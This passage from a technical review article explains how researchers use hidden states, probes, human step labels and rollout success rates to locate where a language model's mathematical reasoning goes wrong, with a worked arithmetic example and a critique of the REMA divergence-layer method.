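# Locating reasoning errors in language models from their hidden states

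## Layers, steps and hidden states: what there is to search

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called the trace, before they answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words. If the final answer is wrong, we can tell from an answer key that the trace failed, but not at which line. A person can check the lines one by one. Researchers have also recorded the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes, compared those from failed solutions with those from correct ones, and looked for the point where they diverge.

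Recording hidden states requires access to a model's weights, so nearly all of the evidence comes from open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. Most of it also comes from mathematics and science questions. It is unclear whether the findings carry over to the largest commercial models, or to legal or medical reasoning.

### How a transformer writes a trace

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, works on tokens: words, fragments of words, or single characters such as a minus sign. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions. An attention block gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier tokens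 and adds the result to the current vector. A feed-forward block then transforms that vector on its own, without looking at other tokens, and adds its result too. For the token at position *i*, the vector after layer *ℓ* is

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + attention(i, ℓ) + feedforward(i, ℓ)

This vector is the hidden state, and there is one for every token at every layer. At the last layer, the model multiplies the newest token's hidden state by a large matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next position.

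Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a hidden state can reflect everything before its token and nothing after it. Each layer also uses only the output of the layer below it. What the last layer computes at one token can therefore affect the hidden states at the next token only through the token that the program drew.

Even small models produce a large amount of data to search. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. That comes to about 100,000 numbers per token, or about 100 million for a trace of a thousand tokens.

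### Two axes, two answers to "where"

Take a small invented example. A model has to compute 5 − 2(3 − 7), and it writes:

1. 3 − 7 = −4.
2. 2 × (−4) = −8.
3. 5 − 8 = −3.
4. Check: 5 − 8 = −3, so the answer is −3.

The right value is 5 − (−8) = 13. Step 3 drops a minus sign, and step 4 repeats the same subtraction as a check. A step is a segment of a trace, here a line. A prefix is the problem plus the trace through a given step. The prefix that ends with step 2 contains no error.

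If the hidden states of this trace go into a table, with the steps from left to right and the layers from bottom to top, they form a grid:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 28 (gives the next token) | s(1, 28) | s(2, 28) | s(3, 28) | s(4, 28) |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| Layer 2 | s(1, 2) | s(2, 2) | s(3, 2) | s(4, 2) |
| Layer 1 | s(1, 1) | s(2, 1) | s(3, 1) | s(4, 1) |

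Hidden states can be arranged in a grid, with time on the horizontal axis and depth of processing on the vertical axis. "The model went wrong at step 3" refers to a column, while "Failed solutions depart from correct ones at layer 20" refers to a row. The model runs through all 28 layers for every token it writes, so layer 20 is involved in both the sound arithmetic of step 1 and the faulty arithmetic of step 3. A reader therefore needs the column to know which line to distrust and the row to know at what depth the computation changed.

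The literature often conflates differences across steps with differences across layers, partly because it uses the same words for both. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) uses "divergence" for a separation over time. It follows hidden states across the turns of a multi-turn task and finds that correct and incorrect episodes separate before they end. Elsewhere, "divergence" means the first layer at which a failed solution lies unusually far from correct ones.

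*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures how much hidden states change over time and how much they change from layer to layer. For each measure, it maps the average difference between correct and incorrect runs at every layer and position in the trace. In the reasoning model, change over time separated the two groups near the end of generation and across many of the higher layers, while change between layers separated them only at a few specific depths. In a non-reasoning model, the differences were small everywhere. Because traces differ in length, the study rescaled them to a common length before averaging. The maps can therefore show that correct and incorrect runs differ late in the trace on average, but not that a particular trace went wrong at step 3.

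Researchers must define which step counts as the error before they can search for it, because the first false step may not be the one after which the model can no longer recover.

### Squeezing a step into one vector

A step contains many tokens, each with its own hidden state, and the model keeps no separate state for the step as a whole, as *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. The cells of the table above therefore depend on how one chooses to construct a single vector for each step.

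Researchers first have to decide where a step begins and ends. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, split traces at blank lines and merged neighbouring blocks until each step held at least 400 tokens. The whole four-line example would be one step under that rule. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check", and merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. Steps 1 to 3 would form a single chunk with the answer −3, and step 4 would form another only if it contained one of the listed phrases.

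The second decision is how to reduce the tokens of a step to one vector, which the field calls pooling. The two common choices are easy to write down. For a text of T tokens, and at a fixed layer,

last token: a = h(T)

mean: a = (h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T)) / T

Averaging the hidden states of a step's tokens discards their order and gives each token the same weight. In step 3 of the example, the only error is a missing minus sign, and averaging over the whole line dilutes any trace it left. Using only the last token's state discards all the others, so information from earlier tokens remains only if attention has carried it forward to that position. The model also uses this state to predict the next token, so part of what it contains concerns the text to come.

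The last token can also mislead because its state may reflect the word itself. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that states at the final word of short true and false statements sometimes grouped by that word. For example, the states for sentences ending in "China" were close together whether the sentences were true or not. Marks and Tegmark used the state at the full stop instead.

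No single choice works best in every experiment. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which looks for the faulty step in the records of AI agents, compared the mean with the last token. With Qwen3.5-9B and before any further refinement of the scores, the mean picked the right step in 39% of cases on one test set and the last token in 29%; on another set, both scored 21%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the last token did better than max pooling, which scores every token and keeps the highest score. However, the scoring direction had been fitted to last tokens. The result therefore shows that such a direction transfers badly to other positions, but leaves open how well a direction fitted to all tokens would do. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 pooling strategies. A researcher who tries several and reports the best one needs to confirm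 the result on fresh data, because that strategy may have come out ahead by chance.

Some studies go further and average hidden states over a whole trace. This is the worst choice for locating an error because it removes the time axis, so comparing the averages can identify a layer but not a step. Averaging also weakens evidence that appears late in the trace. In a trace of forty steps of equal length, a single faulty step contributes only a fortieth of the average.

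### Probes and AUROC

To find out whether a vector carries some piece of information, researchers usually train a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal representations. Training the probe does not change the language model. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products, and converts the sum into a probability, for instance that the answer is correct. The researcher fits the weights on labelled examples and tests the probe on examples that were not used for training.

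The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct case a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy, the share of right verdicts, is easier to understand but misleading when one class dominates. In the MATH data that Zhang and colleagues collected from one 8-billion-parameter model, about 77% of the intermediate answers were correct. A probe that ignored its input and always returned "correct" would therefore reach about 77% accuracy, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

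A high score on either measure doesn't show what the probe has detected. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe on layer 32 classified modes of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but a second probe on the same states identified each question's source dataset equally accurately. When the study removed the linear effects of source dataset, number of answer options and response length, the first probe's accuracy fell to chance. Correct and incorrect traces can also differ in length, difficulty or format, and a probe trained to predict correctness may rely on any of these differences.

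### From true statements to correct reasoning

Before researchers applied this method to reasoning traces, they used it on a simpler problem, judging whether single sentences are true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed each sentence to a model and took the hidden state at the end of the sentence from one of five layers. They then trained a small classifier on the hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. With Llama 2-7b, which has 32 layers, average accuracy was 83% at layer 16 and 71% at the last layer.

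With another model, OPT-6.7b, layer 20 did best on the same sentences, and layer 28 did best on sentences that OPT had generated. Azaria and Mitchell had no good explanation for this. The layer where a probe is most accurate varies with the model and even with the text, which is a reason not to assume that errors arise at that layer. Azaria and Mitchell also expected longer text to be difficult because its hidden states reflect correct and incorrect statements at once. By the end of step 4 in the example, the model has processed a correct −4 and an incorrect −3. They suggested subtracting the state after the previous statement from the current one.

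Critics soon found that these classifiers failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that they had learned something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner sets of statements, including negated ones, and with an experiment on the grid of hidden states. They ran a Llama model on a prompt that ended with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and stored every hidden state. Then they replaced "Toronto" with "Chicago", ran the model again, and swapped in the stored states one at a time, for each token and layer, to see which swaps pushed the model towards the output "TRUE".

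The swaps that mattered fell into three groups. One group covered the end of the statement and its punctuation, where Marks and Tegmark proposed that the model stores the statement's truth. For one short sentence, they could therefore identify both the position and the layer. Doubts continued after this work. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on altered versions of statements, and its subtitle attributes such truth signals to superficial resemblance.

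Zhang and colleagues applied the approach to reasoning models. They cut traces into chunks, had a second model judge the answer in each, and trained probes on the last-layer hidden state at each chunk's last token. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 0.84 on the competition problems of MATH, 0.82 on the school word problems of GSM8K and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on the puzzles, close to guessing, but a probe trained on the puzzles reached 0.81 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

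This work labels answers, so when Zhang and colleagues probed earlier paragraphs of a chunk, they gave each paragraph the label of the answer that followed it. In the example, steps 1 and 2 would both count as "incorrect" because they lead up to −3, although neither contains a mistake. A probe can do well on such labels without being able to tell step 2 from step 3.

### Why look inside at all

Hidden states are worth searching only if they provide something that the text of the trace does not. One hope is that they allow earlier warning, since a probe can score each state as soon as it exists, long before the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this from an unusual kind of model that runs its layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer had appeared, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be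 correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The test covered 412 answers, of which 45 were wrong.

A second hope is that the hidden states hold information that the text lacks. Step 4 of the example reads like a successful check, but the lost sign might still be detectable in the hidden states. In the same study, however, a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text predicted about as well across questions as the hidden states did. Subhnil and colleagues found a small advantage for hidden states on completed traces. Their probe predicted the correctness of the final answer with an AUROC of 0.81 at both model sizes, while a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

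The last hope is that using hidden states will take less computation. Without them, one way to find a failing step is to let the model continue many times from a prefix of the trace and count how often it still reaches the right answer. Each continuation is a rollout. Subhnil and colleagues ran at least 8 rollouts from the problem itself, from each of the first two steps, and from every second step after that. For a trace of twenty steps, this requires at least 96 rollouts, each of which may be long. A probe would replace them with a small calculation on hidden states the model has already produced, provided that it identifies the same step.

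## What counts as the point where reasoning goes wrong

A mathematician reading a failed trace may place the error at a different step than a method based on rollouts would. The mathematician looks for the first incorrect line. The rollout method samples continuations from points along the trace, measures how often the model still reaches the right answer, and places the error where it no longer does. Probes that search hidden states for the failing step are given labels from one method or the other, and a probe's score means little unless we know which method was used.

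The easiest label to produce marks the whole trace as correct or incorrect, without showing where the error is. A program assigns it by comparing the final answer with an answer key. These labels can be wrong. Subhnil and colleagues, who worked with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, found that their grader had rejected "true" where the key had "yes". It had also marked answers as wrong when it could not parse them, which accounts for at least 2,853 of the smaller model's 28,699 incorrect traces.

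A solution can contain a reasoning error and still reach the correct final answer. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions line by line. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in 3.5% on the school word problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. The solutions came from Qwen and Llama models released in 2024 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

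### The first invalid step

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to math problems, each labeled with the earliest step that contains an error, or as error-free. The annotators counted miscalculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing conditions as errors. They judged each step in light of the earlier ones, because a step can be correct on its own but wrong in context. In the example from the previous section, the subtraction in step 3, 5 − 8 = −3, is correct arithmetic and is wrong only because the result of step 2 was −8.

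Step 4 is harder to classify. It repeats a correct subtraction and is consistent with step 3, but its answer is wrong. It could be considered a second error or a valid consequence of the first. Zheng and colleagues label only the earliest error because they consider the correctness of such later steps debatable.

Even experts often disagree about where the earliest error is. For ProcessBench, three experts with doctoral-level training read each solution, and up to two more joined until three gave the same label. They had reference solutions because they had hesitated over the harder problems without them. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts had all agreed on 66.7% of the faulty ones from GSM8K and 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH, compared with 95.9% and 80.1% of the solutions without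 errors. ProcessBench therefore omits many of the cases that people find most ambiguous, and a method that does well on it will probably do worse on an arbitrary failed solution.

Its solutions are also short, with averages between five and nine steps. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built the DeltaBench dataset from the much longer traces of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. It has 1,236 traces on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs of each trace into sections, about 16 per trace, and annotators with master's degrees or doctorates judged every section. For a faulty section, they recorded the step where the error began, an explanation and a correction. They also noted whether the section helped reach the right answer and whether it reconsidered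 earlier work.

These labels cover all the errors in a trace, so they are more informative than a single position, but they are not more objective. He et al. acknowledge that subjective bias may remain. They also used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained errors, so the dataset cannot be used to estimate how common errors are.

### Errors that a trace repairs

Suppose that the example trace had continued differently after step 3:

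4. Check: subtracting −8 means adding 8, so 5 + 8 = 13. The answer is 13.

Step 3 is still invalid, but the trace no longer fails. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) starts from the principle that one wrong step makes a whole chain wrong, but notes that this does not hold when later steps can correct earlier ones. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) introduces two labels for such traces: error propagation, for steps that build on a flawed premise, like the original step 4, and error cessation, for the point where a trace stops building on its mistake, like the new step 4. Language models assign these labels, so the labels' accuracy depends on how well those models reason.

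Reasoning models often reconsider their work. In DeltaBench, about 67.8% of the passages where they did so did not lead to the right answer, but the remaining third is large enough to make failures harder to explain. A model may make a mistake early in a long trace, fix it, and then fail because of something else. The first invalid step would then have nothing to do with the wrong answer.

### The unrecoverable step

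Rollouts avoid this problem because they measure the consequences of a step instead of its validity. Subhnil and colleagues start from the continuation value V(t), the probability that a fresh continuation from prefix t ends with the right answer. Prefix 0 is the problem alone, and prefix T is the whole trace. They estimate V(t) by the share of rollouts that succeed. From it they derive the best reachable value,

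V*(t) = the largest of V(t), V(t+1), …, V(T)

and the unrecoverable step, which they call the PIT step:

unrecoverable step = the first t at which V*(t) ≤ 0.1

Here are invented rollout rates for the original version of the example:

| Prefix | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(t) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| V*(t) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

After step 3, three in ten continuations still correct the lost sign, but after the false check in step 4, none do. Step 3 is therefore the first invalid step, and step 4 is the unrecoverable one. Either can count as the point where the trace failed, depending on the purpose. A teacher correcting the working needs to find step 3, while a program that has to intervene before the model is stuck must do so by the end of step 3.

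In this table, V*(t) equals V(t) everywhere because the rates never rise, but the maximum matters when they do. If every rollout from prefix 2 had failed by chance, the rates would be 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0.3 and 0. A rule that took the first zero would pick step 2, which contains no error. V*(2) would still be 0.3, and the unrecoverable step would still be 4. In practice, an older rule that picks the first step with the lowest estimated value agreed with the definition above on only 15.4% of the 4B traces that had an unrecoverable step partway through.

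Because the definition uses a maximum, we also need the rates at every later prefix of the same trace to know whether step 4 is unrecoverable. We can therefore compute the label only after the trace is complete, and a monitor that runs while the model is writing can at best predict it.

### Three kinds of failure

The definition divides incorrect traces into three types. Let L be the last prefix whose value is above 0.1. Every prefix up to L then has a best reachable value above 0.1, and every later one is at or below it, so the unrecoverable step is L + 1. There are two exceptions:

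- If no prefix is above 0.1, the trace was already unrecoverable at prefix 0, before the model had written anything. Subhnil and colleagues call this a capability gap.
- If the last prefix, T, is above 0.1, the trace never became unrecoverable, although it ended with a wrong answer. This is a near miss.

Every trace between these extremes is a PIT trace, which starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable at some step. The example is a PIT trace with L = 3. If its last rate had been 0.4 instead of 0, it would have been a near miss, with an invalid step but no unrecoverable one. The self-corrected version has no failure type, because only incorrect traces receive one.

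Subhnil and colleagues trained one of their probes on 22,877 incorrect traces from the 4B model. Of these, 12,692 (55%) were capability gaps, which have no unrecoverable step to find within the trace, and 1,214 (5%) were near misses, which never became unrecoverable. Only the 8,971 PIT traces (39%) have an unrecoverable step to locate. Most of the problems came from the upper difficulty levels of the DeepMath-103K collection, and an easier set would presumably give fewer capability gaps.

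Another attempt may well solve a near miss or a PIT trace, but a PIT trace has to restart from before its unrecoverable step. For a capability gap, restarting is unlikely to help the same model, whether from the beginning or partway through. However, the "capability gap" label means only that sampled continuations almost never succeeded, which doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Each continuation was also limited to 4,096 tokens, compared with about 16,000 for the original traces. Continuations that start from the problem alone have the most left to write, so the limit may have made some solvable problems look like capability gaps.

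In some traces, the chance of success drops sharply at the unrecoverable step, but this does not seem to be typical. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed Qwen3-4B traces on problems from the AIME 2026 competition, cut each at ten evenly spaced positions, and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the traces that it plots, success is high at the early cuts, drops sharply and stays low. In the far larger collection of Subhnil and colleagues, the best reachable value was usually low already just before the unrecoverable step, and only a minority of traces still had a value above 0.25. In many traces, then, the step marks where a declining rate crossed 0.1, and the text there need not contain any striking mistake.

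### When rollouts and readers disagree

In the example, the unrecoverable step comes after the first invalid step. The order can also be reversed, because a model may be unable to reach a correct answer from a prefix that contains no mistake. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before a failure began. Some traces reached a correct answer from there, while others failed every time. A single success counts as recovery, so the size of each group depends on the number of continuations sampled.

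*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollouts with the human labels in ProcessBench. Four models each produced 8 rollouts from every step, and the first step from which no rollout succeeded counted as the predicted error. Predictions tended to come too early on questions that a model rarely solved from scratch, because the model failed even from correct prefixes. They came too late when the model repaired the mistake in its rollouts. On questions that a model solved in at least three quarters of its attempts, wrong predictions were more often late than early, and most were off by only a few steps.

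Ding and colleagues treat these mismatches as noise because they want to train a checker that recognises invalid steps. But a late prediction may be exactly right if the goal is to find when a model can no longer recover. That point depends on which model produces the rollouts, since a stronger model might recover from a prefix at which a weaker one always fails. The first invalid step does not depend on which model continues the trace.

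The difference affects systems trained on these labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a language model as judge. The two methods agreed on the location of the error in about 40% of the solutions. They also trained checkers on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench with a score that balances accuracy on faulty and correct solutions. The checker trained on their rollout labels scored 40.1, and one trained on about 264,000 solutions with human labels scored 56.5. The two training sets contained different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But a checker trained on the judge's labels for the same 860,000 solutions scored 46.5, which suggests that the choice of labels affects the score.

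Errors in ProcessBench mostly occur early, within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH. Subhnil and colleagues found that unrecoverable steps occur late, at a median of 70% of the way through a trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. The models, problems and trace lengths also differ, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the different definitions. Still, a probe trained to find one kind of step may flag the wrong part of the trace when used to find the other.

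### How noisy rollout labels are

With only a few rollouts per prefix, the estimated rates are rough. Subhnil and colleagues used K = 8 for most prefixes and K = 16 for some, many of them near the suspected unrecoverable step. One rollout in each set is greedy, which means that the model always takes its most probable token, and the other K − 1 are random samples. If each random sample succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of the estimated rate, for a given greedy result, is

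√((K − 1) · p · (1 − p)) / K

For p = 0.1, this is 0.099 with 8 rollouts and 0.073 with 16. The uncertainty is about as large as the threshold that determines the label.

A prefix from which the greedy rollout fails and a sampled one succeeds 5% of the time should count as unrecoverable. With 8 rollouts, one greedy and seven sampled, a single success gives a rate of 0.125, which is over the threshold, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. With 16 rollouts, one success gives only 0.0625, so it takes two to cross the threshold, and the chance of at least two is about 17%.

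Taking the maximum makes these lucky successes matter more. If four prefixes in a row have this 5% rate and each gets 8 rollouts, the chance that at least one looks recoverable is about 76%. The label then moves to a position after the last lucky prefix. Unlucky zeros near the start of a trace therefore have less effect on the label, but one lucky success near the end can shift it by several steps.

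Subhnil and colleagues labelled some 4B traces twice, with separate sets of rollouts, which let them check how stable the labels were. Of 815 traces classified as PIT traces under one set, 84 (about 10%) changed type under the other, 76 to capability gaps and 8 to near misses. This count excludes any traces whose label moved to a different step without changing type. The set that supplied the reference steps used 4 rollouts per prefix at first and 8 on a second pass, half as many as the other set.

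More rollouts would reduce the random error, but not the bias that comes from counting a rollout as a success whenever its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is wrong. A continuation might drop a second minus sign, cancelling the effect of dropping the first, and still count as a recovery. V(t) is therefore the chance of a right answer, which is higher than the chance of a sound solution. The ProcessBench figures suggest that this difference could matter on hard problems, where about half of the solutions with right answers contained an error.

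### Searching with fewer rollouts

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a binary search to reduce the number of rollouts. The search starts by running k rollouts from the middle of a failed solution. If any of them succeeds, it continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. It keeps halving the remaining part in this way until a single step is left. For a solution of M steps, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM. With 32 steps and 8 rollouts at a time, that is about 40 rollouts instead of 256.

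Luo and colleagues describe the result as the first error, assuming that rollouts produce no false positives or negatives. The running example breaks that assumption. The search would test prefix 2, where the success rate is 0.3, so at least one of 8 independent rollouts would succeed about 94% of the time. The search would then test prefix 3 and return step 4, the unrecoverable step. It would return the first invalid step only if all 8 rollouts from prefix 2 failed. When every rollout fails by chance, the resulting error is worse here than in a full scan, because the search permanently discards the second half of the trace.

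Subhnil and colleagues tested a related search in 2026 on the rollout rates they had already stored for their reference traces. The search checks prefixes at intervals, then bisects the stretch where the best reachable value first falls to the threshold. It came within two steps of the reference step for 80.4% of the traces, reading an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. But the reference step came from the same stored rates, so any error in those rates affected both the search and the reference. The 80.4% therefore measures how well the search reproduces a fuller scan of the same data, not how often either finds the step that unlimited rollouts would identify. It is also not comparable with the accuracy of a probe that has no access to the rates. A search that had to generate 4 or 8 rollouts per prefix would still need roughly 26 to 53 continuations for each failed trace.

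## Finding the layer where a failed solution leaves the correct ones

Rollouts and human readers can place an error at a step but not at a layer, because a layer has no text to check and no prefix to continue from. *REMA* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposed recording the hidden states of many correct solutions and finding the earliest layer at which a failed solution lies unusually far from them. This method needs no labels for individual steps, only the model's answers and an answer key.

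### From answers to a divergence layer

The model first answers every question in a dataset, and a program marks a final answer correct only if its text exactly matches the answer key. For each solution, Li and colleagues then average the hidden states at each layer ℓ over all generated tokens into one vector, z(ℓ). Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so each of its solutions yields 36 vectors, regardless of length.

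The vectors of the correct answers form the reference set, with a separate set for each layer. A failed answer's deviation distance D(ℓ) is the average Euclidean distance, meaning the ordinary straight-line distance, from its vector to the 5 nearest vectors in that set:

D(ℓ) = (‖z(ℓ) − n₁‖ + … + ‖z(ℓ) − n₅‖) / 5

Correct answers also lie some distance from one another. Li and colleagues therefore compute the same quantity for each correct answer, using its 5 nearest neighbours among the other correct ones. The mean μ(ℓ) and standard deviation σ(ℓ) of these distances describe the normal variation at layer ℓ. Then

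divergence layer = the earliest ℓ at which D(ℓ) > μ(ℓ) + 2σ(ℓ)

Here is an invented example with three layers:

| Layer | μ | σ | μ + 2σ | D of the failed answer | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | no |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.5 | yes |
| 3 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 | yes |

The divergence layer is 2. At layer 1, the failed answer is already farther out than the average correct one, but many correct answers are equally far out. This result depends on the choice of 2 as the factor. With a factor of 1, the threshold at layer 1 would be 2.3, and the divergence layer would be 1. If D had stayed below every threshold, the answer would have no divergence layer, even though it would still be wrong.

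### The reasoning manifold

Li and colleagues treat the correct answers' vectors as samples from what they call a reasoning manifold. A manifold is a shape with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. They hypothesize that correct solutions lie on or near the manifold and that failed ones leave it.

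To support this, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the vectors, which is roughly the number of directions in which the points really vary. The estimator takes each point and divides the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points fill d dimensions, the share of them with a ratio of at most r is

F(r) = 1 − r^(−d), so −log(1 − F(r)) = d · log r

and d is the slope of a line fitted to the observed ratios. On a flat sheet, where d = 2, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for one point in four. In ten dimensions, this happens for only about one point in a thousand.

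The hypothesis predicts that correct answers have a dimension far below the 2,048 or 4,096 numbers in a hidden state. The estimates were that low for both correct and failed answers, and which group had the higher dimension depended on the model, the task and the layer. Low dimension therefore doesn't distinguish correct reasoning from failed reasoning. It may only reflect that the answers in a dataset are all ordinary text on similar subjects.

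The distance calculation doesn't depend on the manifold hypothesis. It uses a cloud of points and their nearest neighbours, and it would give the same divergence layers even if the cloud had no manifold structure. Any argument for the method therefore has to be based on the distances.

Li and colleagues also measured how much information the vectors share with the right answer, which they represented by an embedding, a vector that summarises its text. Correct solutions shared more than failed ones in the early layers. They take this as a sign that correct reasoning holds more useful information from the start. A simpler explanation may be that a correct solution usually contains the right answer as text. Early layers are still close to the words themselves, so the average over all tokens would pick up some of that overlap without any reasoning.

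### What the experiments found

The experiments covered eight open-weight models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and LLaVA families. Three of the seven datasets contain only text: GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other four combine questions with images. In one of these, SNLI-VE, the model must decide whether a sentence follows from a picture or contradicts it.

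In the main experiments, failed answers were on average between 21% and 73% farther from their nearest correct neighbours than correct answers were. Li and colleagues call this excess the relative deviation. They tested the three largest models for distance only, on one dataset each. The table gives these results beside those of smaller models from the same families, averaged over layers:

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Distance, correct | Distance, failed | Relative deviation |
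|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | GPQA | 26.4% | 29.40 | 37.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | GPQA | 32.9% | 6.46 | 7.78 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | SNLI-VE | 76.6% | 0.91 | 1.45 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | SNLI-VE | 96.3% | 1.79 | 2.93 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | SNLI-VE | 97.8% | 3.70 | 5.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | SNLI-VE | 97.2% | 14.18 | 25.36 | 0.79 |

The distances can't be compared across models, because each model has its own scale. The gap between failed and correct answers appears in every model, and significance tests indicate that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But those tests compare averages, so they don't show how many individual failures fall within the range of the correct answers. That number matters more for a method that assigns a layer to each failure.

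Li and colleagues also trained a classifier at each layer to tell correct from failed answers, and tested it on held-out answers. Accuracy rose with depth and levelled off in the middle to late layers, sometimes near 100%. But by their grading, Qwen3-4B failed 82.6% of the MATH problems, so unless they balanced the two groups, always guessing "failed" would be about 82.6% accurate. The rise with depth is more informative than the accuracy itself, since a constant guess would score the same at every layer.

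The divergence layer varied by task and, on the same task, by model. For Qwen2.5-VL 3B, it fell most often in the first eight layers on AI2D, which asks questions about school science diagrams, but in layers 24 to 31 on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning failures have no fixed stage, and they present the method as a diagnostic tool for finding the stage in each case. The same variation would also appear if the divergence layer depended on things other than the failure, such as question wording or answer format.

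### Why a divergence layer does not point to a step

*REMA* averages over the whole trace, so it can identify the layer where a failed solution diverges from correct ones, but not the step where the reasoning goes wrong. Its abstract describes the method as identifying "where the reasoning chain begins to go off-track", which a reader could take to mean a step in the trace.

Li and colleagues compared four ways of pooling, including using the last token alone, and failed answers lay farther out under all of them. They chose the mean because it gave one of the most statistically reliable gaps in each of the three settings. The last token gave a larger relative gap in two of the three, including 0.37 compared with 0.27 for the mean for Qwen3-4B on GPQA. Neither method preserves the individual steps, since the mean averages over them and the last token is only the end of the trace.

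Even as a statement about depth, the result is hard to interpret. Suppose the model loses the minus sign in layer 20 while writing step 3 of the 5 − 2(3 − 7) example. It then writes "−3", which becomes part of the input for the following tokens. From then on, the hidden states differ from those of a correct trace at every layer, including the first, because the words differ. The average over the whole trace mixes these later tokens with the ones where the sign was lost. An early divergence layer can therefore result from a mistake made in a much later layer, or merely from different wording.

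Research on true and false statements gives another reason to be cautious about early layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a direction in the hidden states that tracks truth with one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. At layer 7, the negation-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%, so a probe there would mostly respond to the form of the sentence. The layer at which true and false statements became separable also depended on whether the task required recalling a fact or reasoning in several steps. If the same holds for whole solutions, the layer where failed solutions diverge from correct ones would vary between tasks even if the failures were alike.

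### Different questions on each side of the comparison

A model answers each question either correctly or incorrectly, so the reference set and the failures come from different questions. The failed questions are presumably harder on average, and they may concern other topics. If a model solved most of the algebra problems in a dataset but few of the geometry problems, its failures would be mostly about geometry and would lie far from the reference set, which would be mostly algebra. A correctly solved geometry problem would probably lie far out too, if there were few others like it, so the distance would measure topic rather than correctness.

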